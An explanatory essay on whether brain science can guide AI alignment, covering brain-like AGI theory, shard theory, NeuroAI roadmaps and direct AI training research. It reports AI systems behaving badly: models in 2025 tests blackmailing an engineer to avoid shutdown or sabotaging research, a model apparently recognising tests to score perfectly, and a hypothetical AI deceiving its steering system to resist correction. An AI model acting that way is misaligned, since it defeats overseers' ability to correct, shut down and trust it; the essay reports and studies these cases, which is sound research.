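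The prediction covers only AI systems that learn from scratch under an explicit reward. Large language models first learn to imitate what people have written, which gives them a good deal of humanlike behavior without a hypothalamus. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes grants that imitation may make them better at following instructions in a common-sense way, but he doesn't expect AI that learns the way a brain does to share this benefit. His warning therefore applies to a language model to the extent that later training with rewards, rather than imitation, determines what it tries to do.

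### Testing the evidence

Marblestone calls the idea a "sweet lesson", in reply to the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019 was that simple general methods with enormous computing power beat systems that researchers had designed by hand, including brain-inspired ones. Marblestone accepts this for learning itself, but argues that the brain also has many specialised training signals, and that AI researchers could learn from how these signals guide learning. He offers several kinds of evidence, though much of it would look the same if the cortex did not learn from scratch.

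The newest evidence comes from *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), which uses atlases that sort mouse neurons by which genes are active in them. The learning regions (the cortex, striatum and cerebellum) contain enormous numbers of neurons, mostly of the same few types, while the steering regions (the hypothalamus and brainstem) have far fewer neurons and many more types. Chen and Macosko describe both patterns with a power law, in which the number of types grows as the number of neurons raised to an exponent, k. They put k below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. If k were 0.5, for instance, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types, and if k were 1.2, it would have about 250 times as many.

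Proponents of this view explain the difference between the two parts by what each does. Swallowing takes dozens of muscles working in a precise order, and the brainstem must time them so that food doesn't enter the airway. Each of the hundreds of inborn behaviors like this needs its own circuit, whereas a learning region can grow by adding copies of the same unit.

This is good evidence that the steering regions contain a lot of specialised, inborn machinery. It is much weaker evidence about whether the cortex starts out empty. A computer chip uses only a few kinds of component, yet the connections between them can hold detailed instructions, and a cortex could hold a great deal of inborn knowledge in the same way. Chen and Macosko's support for the theory is also not independent. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the concept of the two subsystems and helping them write the paper, and they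 thank Marblestone, whose own essay relies on an earlier atlas paper by Chen.

Experiments on drives have a similar limitation. Besides the loneliness circuit from Dulac's laboratory, Marblestone cites work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech on hypothalamic neurons that control when mice mate. Chen and Macosko add human cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases make it more likely that deep structures contribute to human social feelings. But Pinker, or anyone else who thinks the cortex has rich inborn structure, could accept them all, because stimulating the hypothalamus might also trigger a response that inborn circuits in the cortex organise.

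In the fruit fly, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. This is evidence against the idea that a brain learns from a single reward signal, and many separate predictors would need an arrangement like this. It doesn't show that the mammalian striatum works the same way.

Differences in brain proportions between species also don't show whether intelligence depends on a large learning system or on inborn modules in the cortex. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 percent of the brain in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs. Byrnes concludes that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning system, but someone who thought it depended on inborn modules would expect the same ranking.

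Newborns provide a fairer test. If the cortex starts out useless, everything useful a newborn does must come from somewhere else. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who concluded that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. The theory predicted this, unlike a theory of ready-made cortical skills. However, a skill can be inborn and still arrive late, as teeth do. Experiments on babies are also hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since newborns respond the same way to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has also had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

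The case is strongest for the cerebellum. It has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. Storing a single bit of information about each cell's connections would take more than 6 gigabytes, and the human genome holds less than 1 gigabyte. The genome could still specify the connections with a compact rule, as a short program can draw an elaborate pattern. But genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the similar cells of their mushroom bodies, which suggests that the details are random. If a layer of cells mixes signals at random, the next layer must learn which mixtures are useful. Byrnes believes that many areas of the cortex also have such a layer, but a well-informed critic disagrees.

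He also argues from the uniformity of the cortex, which shades gradually from areas with three layers of cells into areas with six. He thinks this makes more sense if all the areas run versions of one learning procedure on different inputs than if they run unrelated procedures. But he is persuaded most by having spent years trying to explain facts about the mind on the assumption that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, and repeatedly succeeding. It's reasonable for that to encourage him, but it shouldn't persuade anyone else very much, because he can often account for an awkward fact by adding another mechanism, as the exchange with Alexander over willpower showed.

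### Does the cortex really start from scratch?

Byrnes lists several groups who would probably reject this view. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby believe that the cortex has inborn modules for particular problems. Other researchers compare it to an AI model that evolution has already trained and experience only adjusts. The neuroscientists Tony Zador and Blake Richards (with 31 co-authors) discussed learning and innateness across the whole brain in separate 2019 papers. Byrnes replies that neither paper considers whether the cortex and the brainstem might be completely different in this respect.

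A reader who knows closely how the cortex develops raised a more detailed challenge in a comment on Byrnes's essay. When researchers keep an animal's eyelids closed so that it never sees anything, neurons in its visual cortex still respond selectively to edges at particular angles. The connections from the input layer to the layers above it aren't random either. The reader thought evolution would have had good reason to prepare the cortex this way, because there have been edges to see for as long as there have been eyes, and an animal whose cortex is ready for them can find its way around sooner.

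Byrnes asked whether the edge-detecting neurons would still appear without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. He thinks the waves may serve as artificial training data. The reader answered that blocking them disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mice with poorly coordinated waves have trouble following moving stripes. This seems to support Byrnes's view, because a cortex that needs patterned activity from the retina appears to be learning.

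But this defense makes the theory harder to test. If the genes can shape the training data as well as the learning rules and the wiring, they can put a lot of knowledge into the cortex without setting any connection directly. The reader imagined a learning rule whose first step gives every connection its adult value, and a cortex with that rule would still learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition. To refute him, somebody would have to find a circuit in the cortex that produces useful behavior before any activity has trained it, and he already allows for a few minor exceptions.

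Earlier in the exchange, Byrnes had suggested a more practical test, which was to ask whether a future program that does what the cortex does, for the same reasons, could start from random settings. The reader agreed that it probably could, perhaps with slower training, and doubted that what evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary, so they disagreed more about animals than about machines.

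Inborn edge detectors would only slightly weaken the rest of the theory, because they wouldn't determine in advance which neurons come to represent "friend" or "promise". Inborn modules of the kind Pinker proposes would weaken it much more. If people are born with a circuit in the cortex for judging whether an exchange is fair, genes can specify a connection from that circuit to the reward system. The brain would then need far fewer learned predictors, and engineers who copied those predictors would be copying the wrong part of the brain.

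### The missing circuits

Nobody has identified the circuits in the human Steering Subsystem that give rise to compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes presents his examples as the kind of thing researchers should look for, not as accurate descriptions. In a later preprint, he asks how the pattern of brain activity that represents an insult could set off the right inborn reaction. His answer, which he calls a sketch, combines simple visual cues from the superior colliculus with learned predictions in the amygdala and signals from the brainstem that control attention and the speed of learning.

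Even Byrnes's simpler examples are uncertain. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, he attributes fear of spiders to a midbrain circuit that detects something small, black and scuttling, after which the cortex learns that spiders are frightening. But he mentions a study in which pictures of spiders had no effect on a person with intact midbrain vision and no visual cortex. Byrnes suspects that the circuit responds only to a spider's movement and that a video would have had an effect. He may be right, but he bases this mainly on introspection.

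Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects, new research groups and more than a few years. One approach would be to compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He hopes researchers can learn something useful for AI without first understanding the whole brain.

It is also unclear how much a complete list of drives would help. Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment may be hard partly because engineers give AI systems such simple objectives, while animals have many opposing drives. A richer set of rewards can protect against more dangers, but only those that resemble what animals have already survived. Chen and Macosko's own examples include animals whose drives lead them to act against their own interests. Caribou time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat grow according to temperature,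 so in a warming climate the herds migrate at the usual time and miss the best food. People with the full human set of drives still eat too much sugar and become addicted to drugs.

### When the learner outgrows its teacher

The first reader to comment on *Inner alignment in the brain* objected that even if researchers found the circuits and engineers built them into an AI, the design would still depend on the relative strength of the two parts. If the learning part became much stronger, it could probably find a way to deceive or get round the steering part, to collect more reward or prevent further changes to itself. Byrnes agreed completely. He wrote that unless engineers took great care, the AI's values would become fixed once it was clever enough to undermine the steering part, and people would have to hope that those were values they liked.

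People already interfere with their own steering circuits in a small way. Chen and Macosko discuss drugs that mimic the hormone GLP-1, which have shown promise against addiction. These drugs act on hundreds of groups of cells in the steering regions and on some learning regions. A person who takes one to stop drinking is using learned knowledge of medicine to change the drives that an inborn system produces. Most people would rightly approve of the result, but as in Byrnes's example of surgery, the brainstem had no way to check the plan.

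One reason Byrnes gave for hope is that an artificial steering part need not be as simple as a brainstem. Engineers could use weaker AI systems to steer a stronger one. They could run many copies of the weaker systems, run them faster, and give them tools for inspecting what the stronger one has learned. In his 2026 revision, though, Byrnes warned against relying on inspection tools. Even if someone could decode one learned concept with enough effort, a brain-like AI would have millions and would keep changing them. A company that paused its AI to examine them might lose to a competitor that didn't.

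His other hope is to give the AI, early on, a motive for leaving the steering part alone. Something like this may be at work in an example that has made the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton more optimistic. A baby has great influence over a far more capable mother without having to outwit her, because her maternal instinct makes her want to look after it. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn Hinton's remark into a speculative research programme.

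A mother's understanding of babies changes far less over the years than an advanced AI's understanding of the world might. Byrnes worries that an AI that accepts correction today could learn to think in quite different concepts, and might then no longer be willing to be corrected. In 2020 he called this his standard example of a safety problem that may have no solution.

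## The view that people are evidence about alignment even if the mechanism is unknown

A child who loves the family dog usually still loves it after learning that dogs are made of cells and cells of molecules, even though the child's idea of a dog has changed a great deal. Byrnes worries that an advanced AI's values would not survive much larger changes of this kind. People's values seem to survive the small ones routinely, though nobody knows how. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI alignment researchers, think such cases deserve far more attention. Their 2022 essay, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, starts from the fact that every person is a general intelligence that came to care about particular things. Some process caused this, so a true explanation exists even if nobody has found it.

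Their main example is a standard exercise in alignment theory, which is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, but it is hard to make a program's goal refer to real diamonds rather than, for example, the readings of its diamond sensors. Theorists have studied the problem using idealised machines that nobody could build. Turner compares this to looking for a lost phone at coordinates a friend suggested for no reason. He would start by asking how people who already like diamonds came to like them.

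Facts about people can rule out theories of alignment well before anyone knows how the brain works. Suppose a theory predicts that any agent trained with rewards will end up caring only about reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them lifelong bliss and killed their child, so the theory is wrong about at least one kind of agent. This doesn't show how common such agents are or how to build one. One reader compared the essay's title to announcing that nuclear forces hold untapped energy, when the hard part is getting it out, and that is a fair criticism of the essay as a guide to engineering. Another objected that nobody values diamonds for their chemistry, which is true, but the example of the dog works just as well.

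Pope goes further and wants engineers to copy the process that forms human values as closely as they can. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023), he compared two ways to reproduce a painting. A photograph captures everything the photographer thought to record, while a painter's copy is less exact but also has brushstrokes and the smell of paint, which might matter. Since nobody can list everything that matters in human values, Pope prefers the painter's method. Filan pointed out that a camera gives much finer control, and Pope agreed that the analogy fails there. Engineers also can't repeat a process unless they know roughly what it is, just as a painter has to know how to paint. Pope's proposal therefore needs some brain science that the argument from existence doesn't.

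### What the genes can reach

Turner argues that the process must be fairly simple. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he asks how genes could make people afraid of death. An inborn circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear would face the problem that Byrnes's learned predictors are meant to solve, because nothing fixes in advance which neurons will store a learned concept. An engineer would face the same difficulty in writing a program, before training an AI, to find the AI's future concept of a tree.

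Turner applies the point much more widely. He infers that genes cannot directly detect whether someone is thinking about their family, planning to cheat on a partner or looking at a person of higher status. Genes can use signals that arrive at a fixed place, so an inborn circuit could take input from the eye and give a reward at the sight of a cute face. If that is all they can do, values must grow out of simple inborn signals and what each person learns within a lifetime. The argument would be more straightforward if the cortex learns from scratch, but Turner doesn't think it depends on that.

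He considers the possibility that the concept of a person always forms in the same position relative to the visual areas, where an inborn circuit could locate it. But the cortex is organised very differently in people blind from birth, so a circuit wired to the usual position would miss the concept, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others the circuit produced. This is a good argument against one kind of circuit, though evolution may have produced others.

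Readers suggested two mechanisms. The first starts from the fact that animals were finding food and avoiding danger long before their brains could learn complicated models of the world. Evolution could have connected the newer learning machinery to these older bodily controls, and hunger could then set a goal without any gene locating the concept "food". Turner thought this sounded right, but didn't see how it would help explain love for one's family. The second was imprinting. A gosling hatches with a tendency to follow a large moving thing, and this lasts long enough for it to learn what its mother looks like. The inborn detector is too simple to recognise her, but it can direct the learning at the right target. It can also fail in a predictable way, as when goslings follow a person.

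Pope accepts a version of this. In AXRP he agrees with Byrnes's explanation of the salt-deprived rats, in which a learned predictor links an inborn need to its target. So "inaccessible" is too strong if it means that genes cannot influence learned concepts at all. Turner has also become less confident that genes can't reach learned concepts. In 2022 he put the chance that genes reach each of several interesting kinds of thought at 3 to 8 percent. In October 2024 he raised the figure to 30 percent because a technique called gradient routing lets engineers steer what an artificial network learns into a chosen region, and genes might be able to do the same.

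### A child and a sweet drink

Shard theory is Turner and Pope's account of what simple signals and learning produce. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. Their example begins with a baby who happens to drink from a pouch of juice. The sugar triggers an inborn reward, which strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing just before, such as guiding the baby's hand to a pouch in plain view. The next time a pouch is within reach, the baby is more likely to grab it. At this stage the shard is little more than a reflex, and it does nothing when the juice is out of sight.

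As the baby builds a model of the house and its contents, the reward can strengthen more elaborate steps towards juice, such as turning round to look for the pouch and, later, remembering that it is probably in the kitchen. By the time the child can plan a trip to the fridge, the juice shard has become a tendency to favour plans that the child expects to end in juice.

Other rewards build other shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts become a friendship shard.

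Turner and Pope describe a decision as a kind of bidding between shards. Suppose the child has one pouch of juice left and a friend is visiting. The juice shard bids 5 for drinking it all and 2 for sharing it, while the friendship shard bids −3 for drinking it all and 4 for sharing it. Sharing wins by 6 to 2. If the friend is away and doesn't come to mind, the friendship shard makes no bid, and the child drinks the whole pouch. On this account, it is a mistake to ask whether the child is really generous or really greedy.

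The child also ends up wanting juice and a friend's company rather than reward itself. Reward shaped these wants, but it need not be what the child is now trying to get. Shard theory uses this to explain why people often refuse a drug they know would be intensely rewarding. The shards they already have, for friends or for health, weigh against taking it.

An experiment with an artificial network is consistent with this account. Researchers trained the network to cross mazes with randomly placed walls and a piece of cheese that was always near the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network still headed for the corner. Turner's group later examined the network and found two influences on its movements, one towards the corner and one towards any cheese nearby. Pope counts this as support, and it is a good example of context-dependent goals in a small system. But the designers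 had wanted the network to look for cheese, so training also produced a shard they did not intend, the one that drew it to the corner.

### What the view needs from neuroscience

The argument from existence depends on only one claim about the brain, that human values have causes inside and outside it. Shard theory also depends on it being roughly true that people acquire most of their values because inborn rewards, acting on a learned model of the world, strengthen some of their thoughts and actions. But Turner and Pope don't need to separate an old brain from a new one, map System 1 and System 2, or know which evolved first.

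Plenty of evidence supports the part about reward. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares the theory with research on learning and finds that it fits conditioning well. In one experiment, people searched for coloured circles, and the colours that had previously earned them money caught their attention faster. The effect was larger in people who released more dopamine.

But conditioning is only one way to learn. An office worker who is thirsty may leave a carton of juice alone because it belongs to a colleague, without ever having been punished for taking it. The same review says that people get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans by imitation or from what others tell them, and that they can direct their own attention towards a goal. Pope can account for some of this, because he thinks most human thinking comes from learning to predict, with reward steering it. A child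 could learn a rule about property by predicting what adults say and do. There is still a gap, because the theory explains much more about how someone comes to like juice than about how they come to believe in private property.

Another difficulty is that identical twins who grow up apart often have similar preferences. *The heritability of human values* uses findings of this kind to argue against shard theory. Pope expects most traits to be about half genetic, but thinks genes act mainly through the reward circuits. For example, a person born with a stronger response to sugar will probably learn to like sweets. Byrnes similarly guesses that describing the inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

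Religion is harder for shard theory to explain. When Filan asked how genes could affect how often someone prays, Pope suggested that they might set how rewarding it is to feel awe. This is possible, but it is easy to invent a similar explanation for almost any trait. Pope admits that most of the theory's successes are explanations of things people already knew, but he argues that it couldn't explain just anything. If people were naturally anxious around tall sunflowers, the theory would have no inborn reward to trace the anxiety to. This means the theory has some content, though a successful prediction about something nobody had yet measured would be much better evidence for it.

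### Whether people can stand in for other minds

The objection that people behave well partly because they are roughly equal in power also applies to Turner and Pope's argument. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems as they do people. The usual reply is that parents love children who are entirely in their power, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals that could never retaliate. These examples show that an intelligent being can care about a much weaker one, but not that the care would last without any outside check, since parents and vegetarians also live among equals. One defender of Turner and Pope's essay agreed that a person who had grown up able to destroy all opposition would probably not turn out well.

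Turner and Pope would answer that nobody should predict what a mechanism can do before understanding it. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes. This is a good reason to study people but not to expect success, because many natural mechanisms do have limits.

Pope also treats billions of people as billions of experiments, each with slightly different rewards and experiences, whereas the human species evolved only once. But all those people share nearly the same inborn endowment. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they give as much information about the wider average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. At a correlation of 0.1, eight billion people are equivalent to about ten independent cases. Nobody knows the actual correlation, and it depends on the question. Billions of people are excellent evidence about how different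 childhoods affect a human brain, but they are close to a single case if the question is what a learner with quite different rewards would come to value. A dog that grows up in a human family still develops a dog's values, even though it has many of the same experiences as the children.

Byrnes's account of sociopaths shows where he disagrees with this view. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that kindness and respect for norms seem natural to people because of an inborn drive, roughly to feel liked and admired, that he calls Approval Reward. In the discussion of that essay, he attributes sociopathy mainly to very weak versions of this drive and a similar one for sympathy. He therefore expects a brain-like AI without such drives to be what *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls a "ruthless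 sociopath". If he is right, most people are misleading evidence about such an AI, because they have the drives it would lack.

Pope concedes that some people are evil, and that a theory which ruled this out would be wrong about humans. He claims only that learning by prediction and reward can produce good values, not that it always will. Supporters of Turner and Pope see the variation as encouraging. Picking the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten halvings of the group. If so little selection makes a noticeable difference, they argue, engineers who understood the causes could go much further. Perhaps they could, but the differences among people don't show that much larger ones are possible, just as the height of the tallest person in a thousand is no evidence that anyone could grow to ten metres. The comparison with sociopaths is more useful for finding causes. If Byrnes has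 identified the right drive, that supports Turner and Pope's advice to study people, but it also means the choice of rewards matters more than they tend to suggest.

Nobody has tested whether human values would stay stable if people became much more capable. One critic of the essay argued that people's values look stable only because people are limited, and that their values would drift towards something new if they could redesign themselves. The critic's example was that after contraception, people decided that sex was what they had valued all along. Turner replied by asking whether someone who could choose among pills that changed their values, and who understood what each would do, would pick one that made them want to kill. Most people wouldn't, but the critic was worried about many small changes that each seem reasonable to the person making them, and Turner's example doesn't rule those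 out. Turner says he wants to find the principles by which people form values and use them in a different design, not build an enlarged human.

Filan asked why, in that case, Pope wasn't trying to raise an AI like a child. Pope was instead working on software to compare two versions of a language model over many conversations and flag changes nobody had thought to look for, such as a new fondness for geese. He answered that the usual way of training these models already resembles human learning in the ways that matter, and that some features of the brain would be bad to copy. For example, a person can adopt a new moral philosophy through private thought without showing it, whereas the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, changed only when engineers trained it on text they could read.

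## Two answers to the gap in knowledge: do the brain science first, or study AI directly

Pope can compare two versions of a language model because its developers keep both, but nobody has the earlier versions of the human brain. A reader of *The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved* thought this made the essay much less useful. Even if evolution solved the problem, there is no record of how, because the older brain didn't design the newer one. People also know too little about the brain to describe the solution properly. The reader pointed out that the best terms available are "System 1" and "System 2", even though the two aren't really distinct processes.

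Some researchers want to close this gap by working out how the brain works, while others would study AI systems directly. Both groups can accept the objection that the brain is poorly understood. AI systems are poorly understood too, and the groups disagree about which system people could come to understand in time.

### Learning how the brain does it

The simplest argument for closing the gap comes from Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021). A full understanding of the procedures that the human brain follows would have to include a recipe for a general intelligence at least as well aligned as a typical person. This is hard to dispute, but a typical person is a low standard for a machine with far more power. Charlie Steiner, one of Berg's readers, suspected that people's mental limits help shape their moral development. If so, a design that was trustworthy at the human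 level might stop being trustworthy with ten times the resources. Byrnes replied that remarkably inventive people don't seem to have worse motives than anyone else, but this is evidence only about differences within the human range, and Steiner was asking about what lies beyond it.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) set out a much more detailed roadmap, about 100 pages long, in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They want to copy particular human features rather than whole people, who wage wars and favour their own group. These features include perception that still works in unfamiliar conditions, caution when exploring, the ability to grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal meaning of the words, cooperation based on modelling other minds, and drives that weaken once satisfied. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that cares only about making paper clips takes the whole world apart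 for raw material. If each paper clip brought it less reward than the last, it would have less and less reason to continue.

One of the roadmap's writers made the case to other neuroscientists in an essay for The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* To explain robust perception, the essay uses a photograph of the writer's chihuahua, Marvin. An image-recognition program labels the dog correctly, but after a change too slight for a person to notice, it confidently labels him a microwave. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and bigger datasets and more computing power haven't got rid of them. The writer thinks faults like this will matter more as AI systems begin to act on their own. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney urged a journalist to leave his wife, but it could do little harm because it could only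 talk.

Mineault and colleagues examine seven routes from the brain to safer AI. The table gives their own estimates.

| Route | What it would take | Their view of its feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model the senses by training networks to predict how neurons respond | About 3 hours of recording for the first visual area of a macaque's cortex, 8 for a mouse's, and 26 for a higher visual area in a macaque | Within reach in animals, speculative in people |
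| Simulate a whole animal, including its body | Recordings of brain and behavior in freely moving animals, beyond the 100,000 hours of brain data already public | Rapid progress likely, but the benefit to safety is hard to judge |
| Simulate a brain cell by cell from a wiring diagram | $20–59 trillion for a human diagram made with electron microscopes, or perhaps under $1 billion with newer methods | Perhaps the most direct route to humanlike AI, but dependent on breakthroughs |
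| Build AI from separate models of human reasoning that engineers can inspect | Very large experiments on human behavior, a new programming language and a lot of computing power | Possible with 2024 technology and a concerted effort |
| Train AI on brain data | At least tens of hours of recording per person, ideally hundreds | Gains in vision and speech, but none yet that bear directly on safety |
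| Infer what the brain rewards | Better tests for comparing models, and recordings of natural behavior | Promising, but present methods can't single out the right answer |
| Use neuroscience methods to examine AI | Little new brain data | Already useful, though AI researchers may have absorbed most of the ideas |

Modelling vision is among the most advanced of these, but it may add little to what AI engineers can already do. Mineault and colleagues tested this by using a small artificial network, made resistant to adversarial examples, as a stand-in for the brain. Other networks then learned a simple classification task from this teacher network. On adversarial examples, a network that had learned only the teacher's answers was right 45 percent of the time, while one that had also copied the teacher's internal activity was right 62 percent of the time. But the standard defence, training a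 network directly on adversarial examples, reached 68 percent without any copying, and combining the two methods added at most 1 percentage point. In a second test, with small photographs, the benefit of copying shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity, and recordings from real brains are noisy.

Asking people questions is usually an easier way to get training data for AI than recording their brains. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second. The best rate the roadmap lists for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, is about 7, and each scanner needs its own room and staff. Brain data would therefore be worth collecting mainly where people can't or won't say what is going on in their minds, as with hidden motives or moral intuitions. Mineault and colleagues cite one attempt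 to train language models on scans of people making moral decisions. The training showed no benefit, possibly because there was too little data.

The attempt to infer what the brain rewards is the most relevant to alignment, and it overlaps with Byrnes's programme. One method is to train networks on different objectives and see which network's activity best predicts activity in the brain. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so a good match doesn't reveal what their brains had learned to do. The cell atlases that Chen and Macosko analysed in 2026 help to show where the brain's inborn machinery is most varied, but they don't show what the brain rewards.

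In a comment on Berg's essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested a useful way to choose among features. An AI that predicts people well has to model their beliefs and feelings, so it should learn to do so even if no one copies that ability from the brain. But it may not come to share those feelings, because it can predict people accurately without being moved by what they feel. By this test, ordinary training would produce many of the features on the roadmap's list, including the ability to work out what a speaker means. Brain research would contribute most on motives, although its methods are weakest there.

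The essay in The Transmitter concedes that neuroscientists don't know why people resist adversarial examples, how they balance competing rewards or how they simulate other minds. It argues for large-scale neuroscience of every kind. The US BRAIN Initiative and other funders have invested heavily in some of this work over the past decade, and E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech are building tools for mapping circuits and recording activity across the whole human brain. These tools would help medicine and basic science whatever happens in AI, so they are easier to justify than a project whose only purpose is safety.

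### Studying the machines instead

Mineault and colleagues also supply much of the best case for studying AI directly. A researcher studying an artificial network can read every connection and the activity of every unit, without noise, in response to any input. They can also copy activity from one run into another, delete or swap whole layers, and run the network again. Anthropic once made its language model Claude bring every conversation back to the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening a pattern of activity inside it. As of 2024, neuroscientists could record the activity of nearly every neuron only in a tiny worm and in zebrafish, and they had far cruder ways to change that activity. Mineault and colleagues therefore call the study of AI's inner workings "in a sense, an ideal neuroscience".

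Researchers can see everything inside an AI model, but that doesn't mean they understand it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on Scott Alexander's blog, describes how researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as "cat", and found nothing so simple. In 2023 they had some early success matching concepts to combinations of neurons, but by 2024 and 2025 this method was failing on real language models. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a combination that supposedly meant "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

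The outlook may have improved since then. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire examined Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and estimated that roughly 90 percent of the units he counted have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this important work, but he warns against comparing the figure directly with a much lower earlier one and doubts that it means anyone will soon understand these models fully. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. The field has gone from excitement to disappointment and back within a few years. These swings show that its results have been unreliable, but also that researchers can find their mistakes quickly when they can repeat an experiment on the same network.

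They can also repeat the training itself with one thing changed. In fictional scenarios tested in 2025, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one version, the AI reads company emails and learns that it is about to be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22 percent of the time, averaged across temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

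They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resists temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then produced new responses in which the AI did the right thing and also explained its values. The rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

In the next set of training conversations, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude gave a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that tempted the AI itself. The advice also carried over better to a separate, broader audit, where the model trained on it did best.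 Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but didn't reduce bad behavior in the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues could also find out which steps in producing the advice mattered by leaving out one at a time, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice and change only one thing. Claude had drafted a user's question and improved it, then drafted an answer and rewrote it to fit the constitution. The rate rose to 2 percent, which was within the margin of error, when they left out improving the question, and to 19 percent when they left out rewriting the answer.

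This research still draws on some psychology, but it needs no neuroscience. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Some of the stories featured characters who set healthy boundaries and dealt well with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues hoped that a model that had learned about character from human writing would generalise as a psychologically healthy person does. They admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work. Direct study, like evolution, can therefore produce a solution that nobody can fully explain, but in this case the company has a record of every step and anyone there can test the solution again.

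### How far the training reaches

The results with advice are encouraging because the training looked so different from the test. But Kutasov and colleagues could test Claude only for certain kinds of misbehavior, so they can't rule out that it would still take harmful action on its own in other situations.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of their documents survived further training with rewards. However, that further training was itself meant to make the model less harmful, so it was a gentler test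 than OpenAI's. The two teams also used different models and documents, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to the gentler test.

A perfect score on a safety test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, but a speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes this to the model recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic had trained this model directly on temptation scenarios. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. People also behave better when they know someone is watching, but with an AI, researchers can at least look inside for signs that it has noticed.

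### Time, cost and what success would bring

Studying AI directly is much faster. Anthropic published the blackmail tests in 2025 and by May 2026 had an account of what reduced the behavior. Mineault and colleagues chose main projects that a coordinated effort might achieve within seven years, and these stop well short of a human brain. One would simulate the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons. They estimate that the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, computing power would grow roughly 75 to 1,350 times in the time it takes the number of recorded neurons to double once. The number that imaging can record doubles every 1.6 years, which is still slower than the growth in AI computing power.

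The difference in cost is smaller than it looks from the trillions in the table. A wiring diagram of a mouse brain might cost about $7 million, after $10 million for equipment, if a new way of labelling neurons removes the need for people to check the results. Three million tokens of advice are about as much text as two dozen novels, and a company can generate them with a model it already has. But the experiment was cheap only because Anthropic had already paid to build Claude. Researchers outside the large companies can do similar work on models with public weights, though these may not be the models that most need study.

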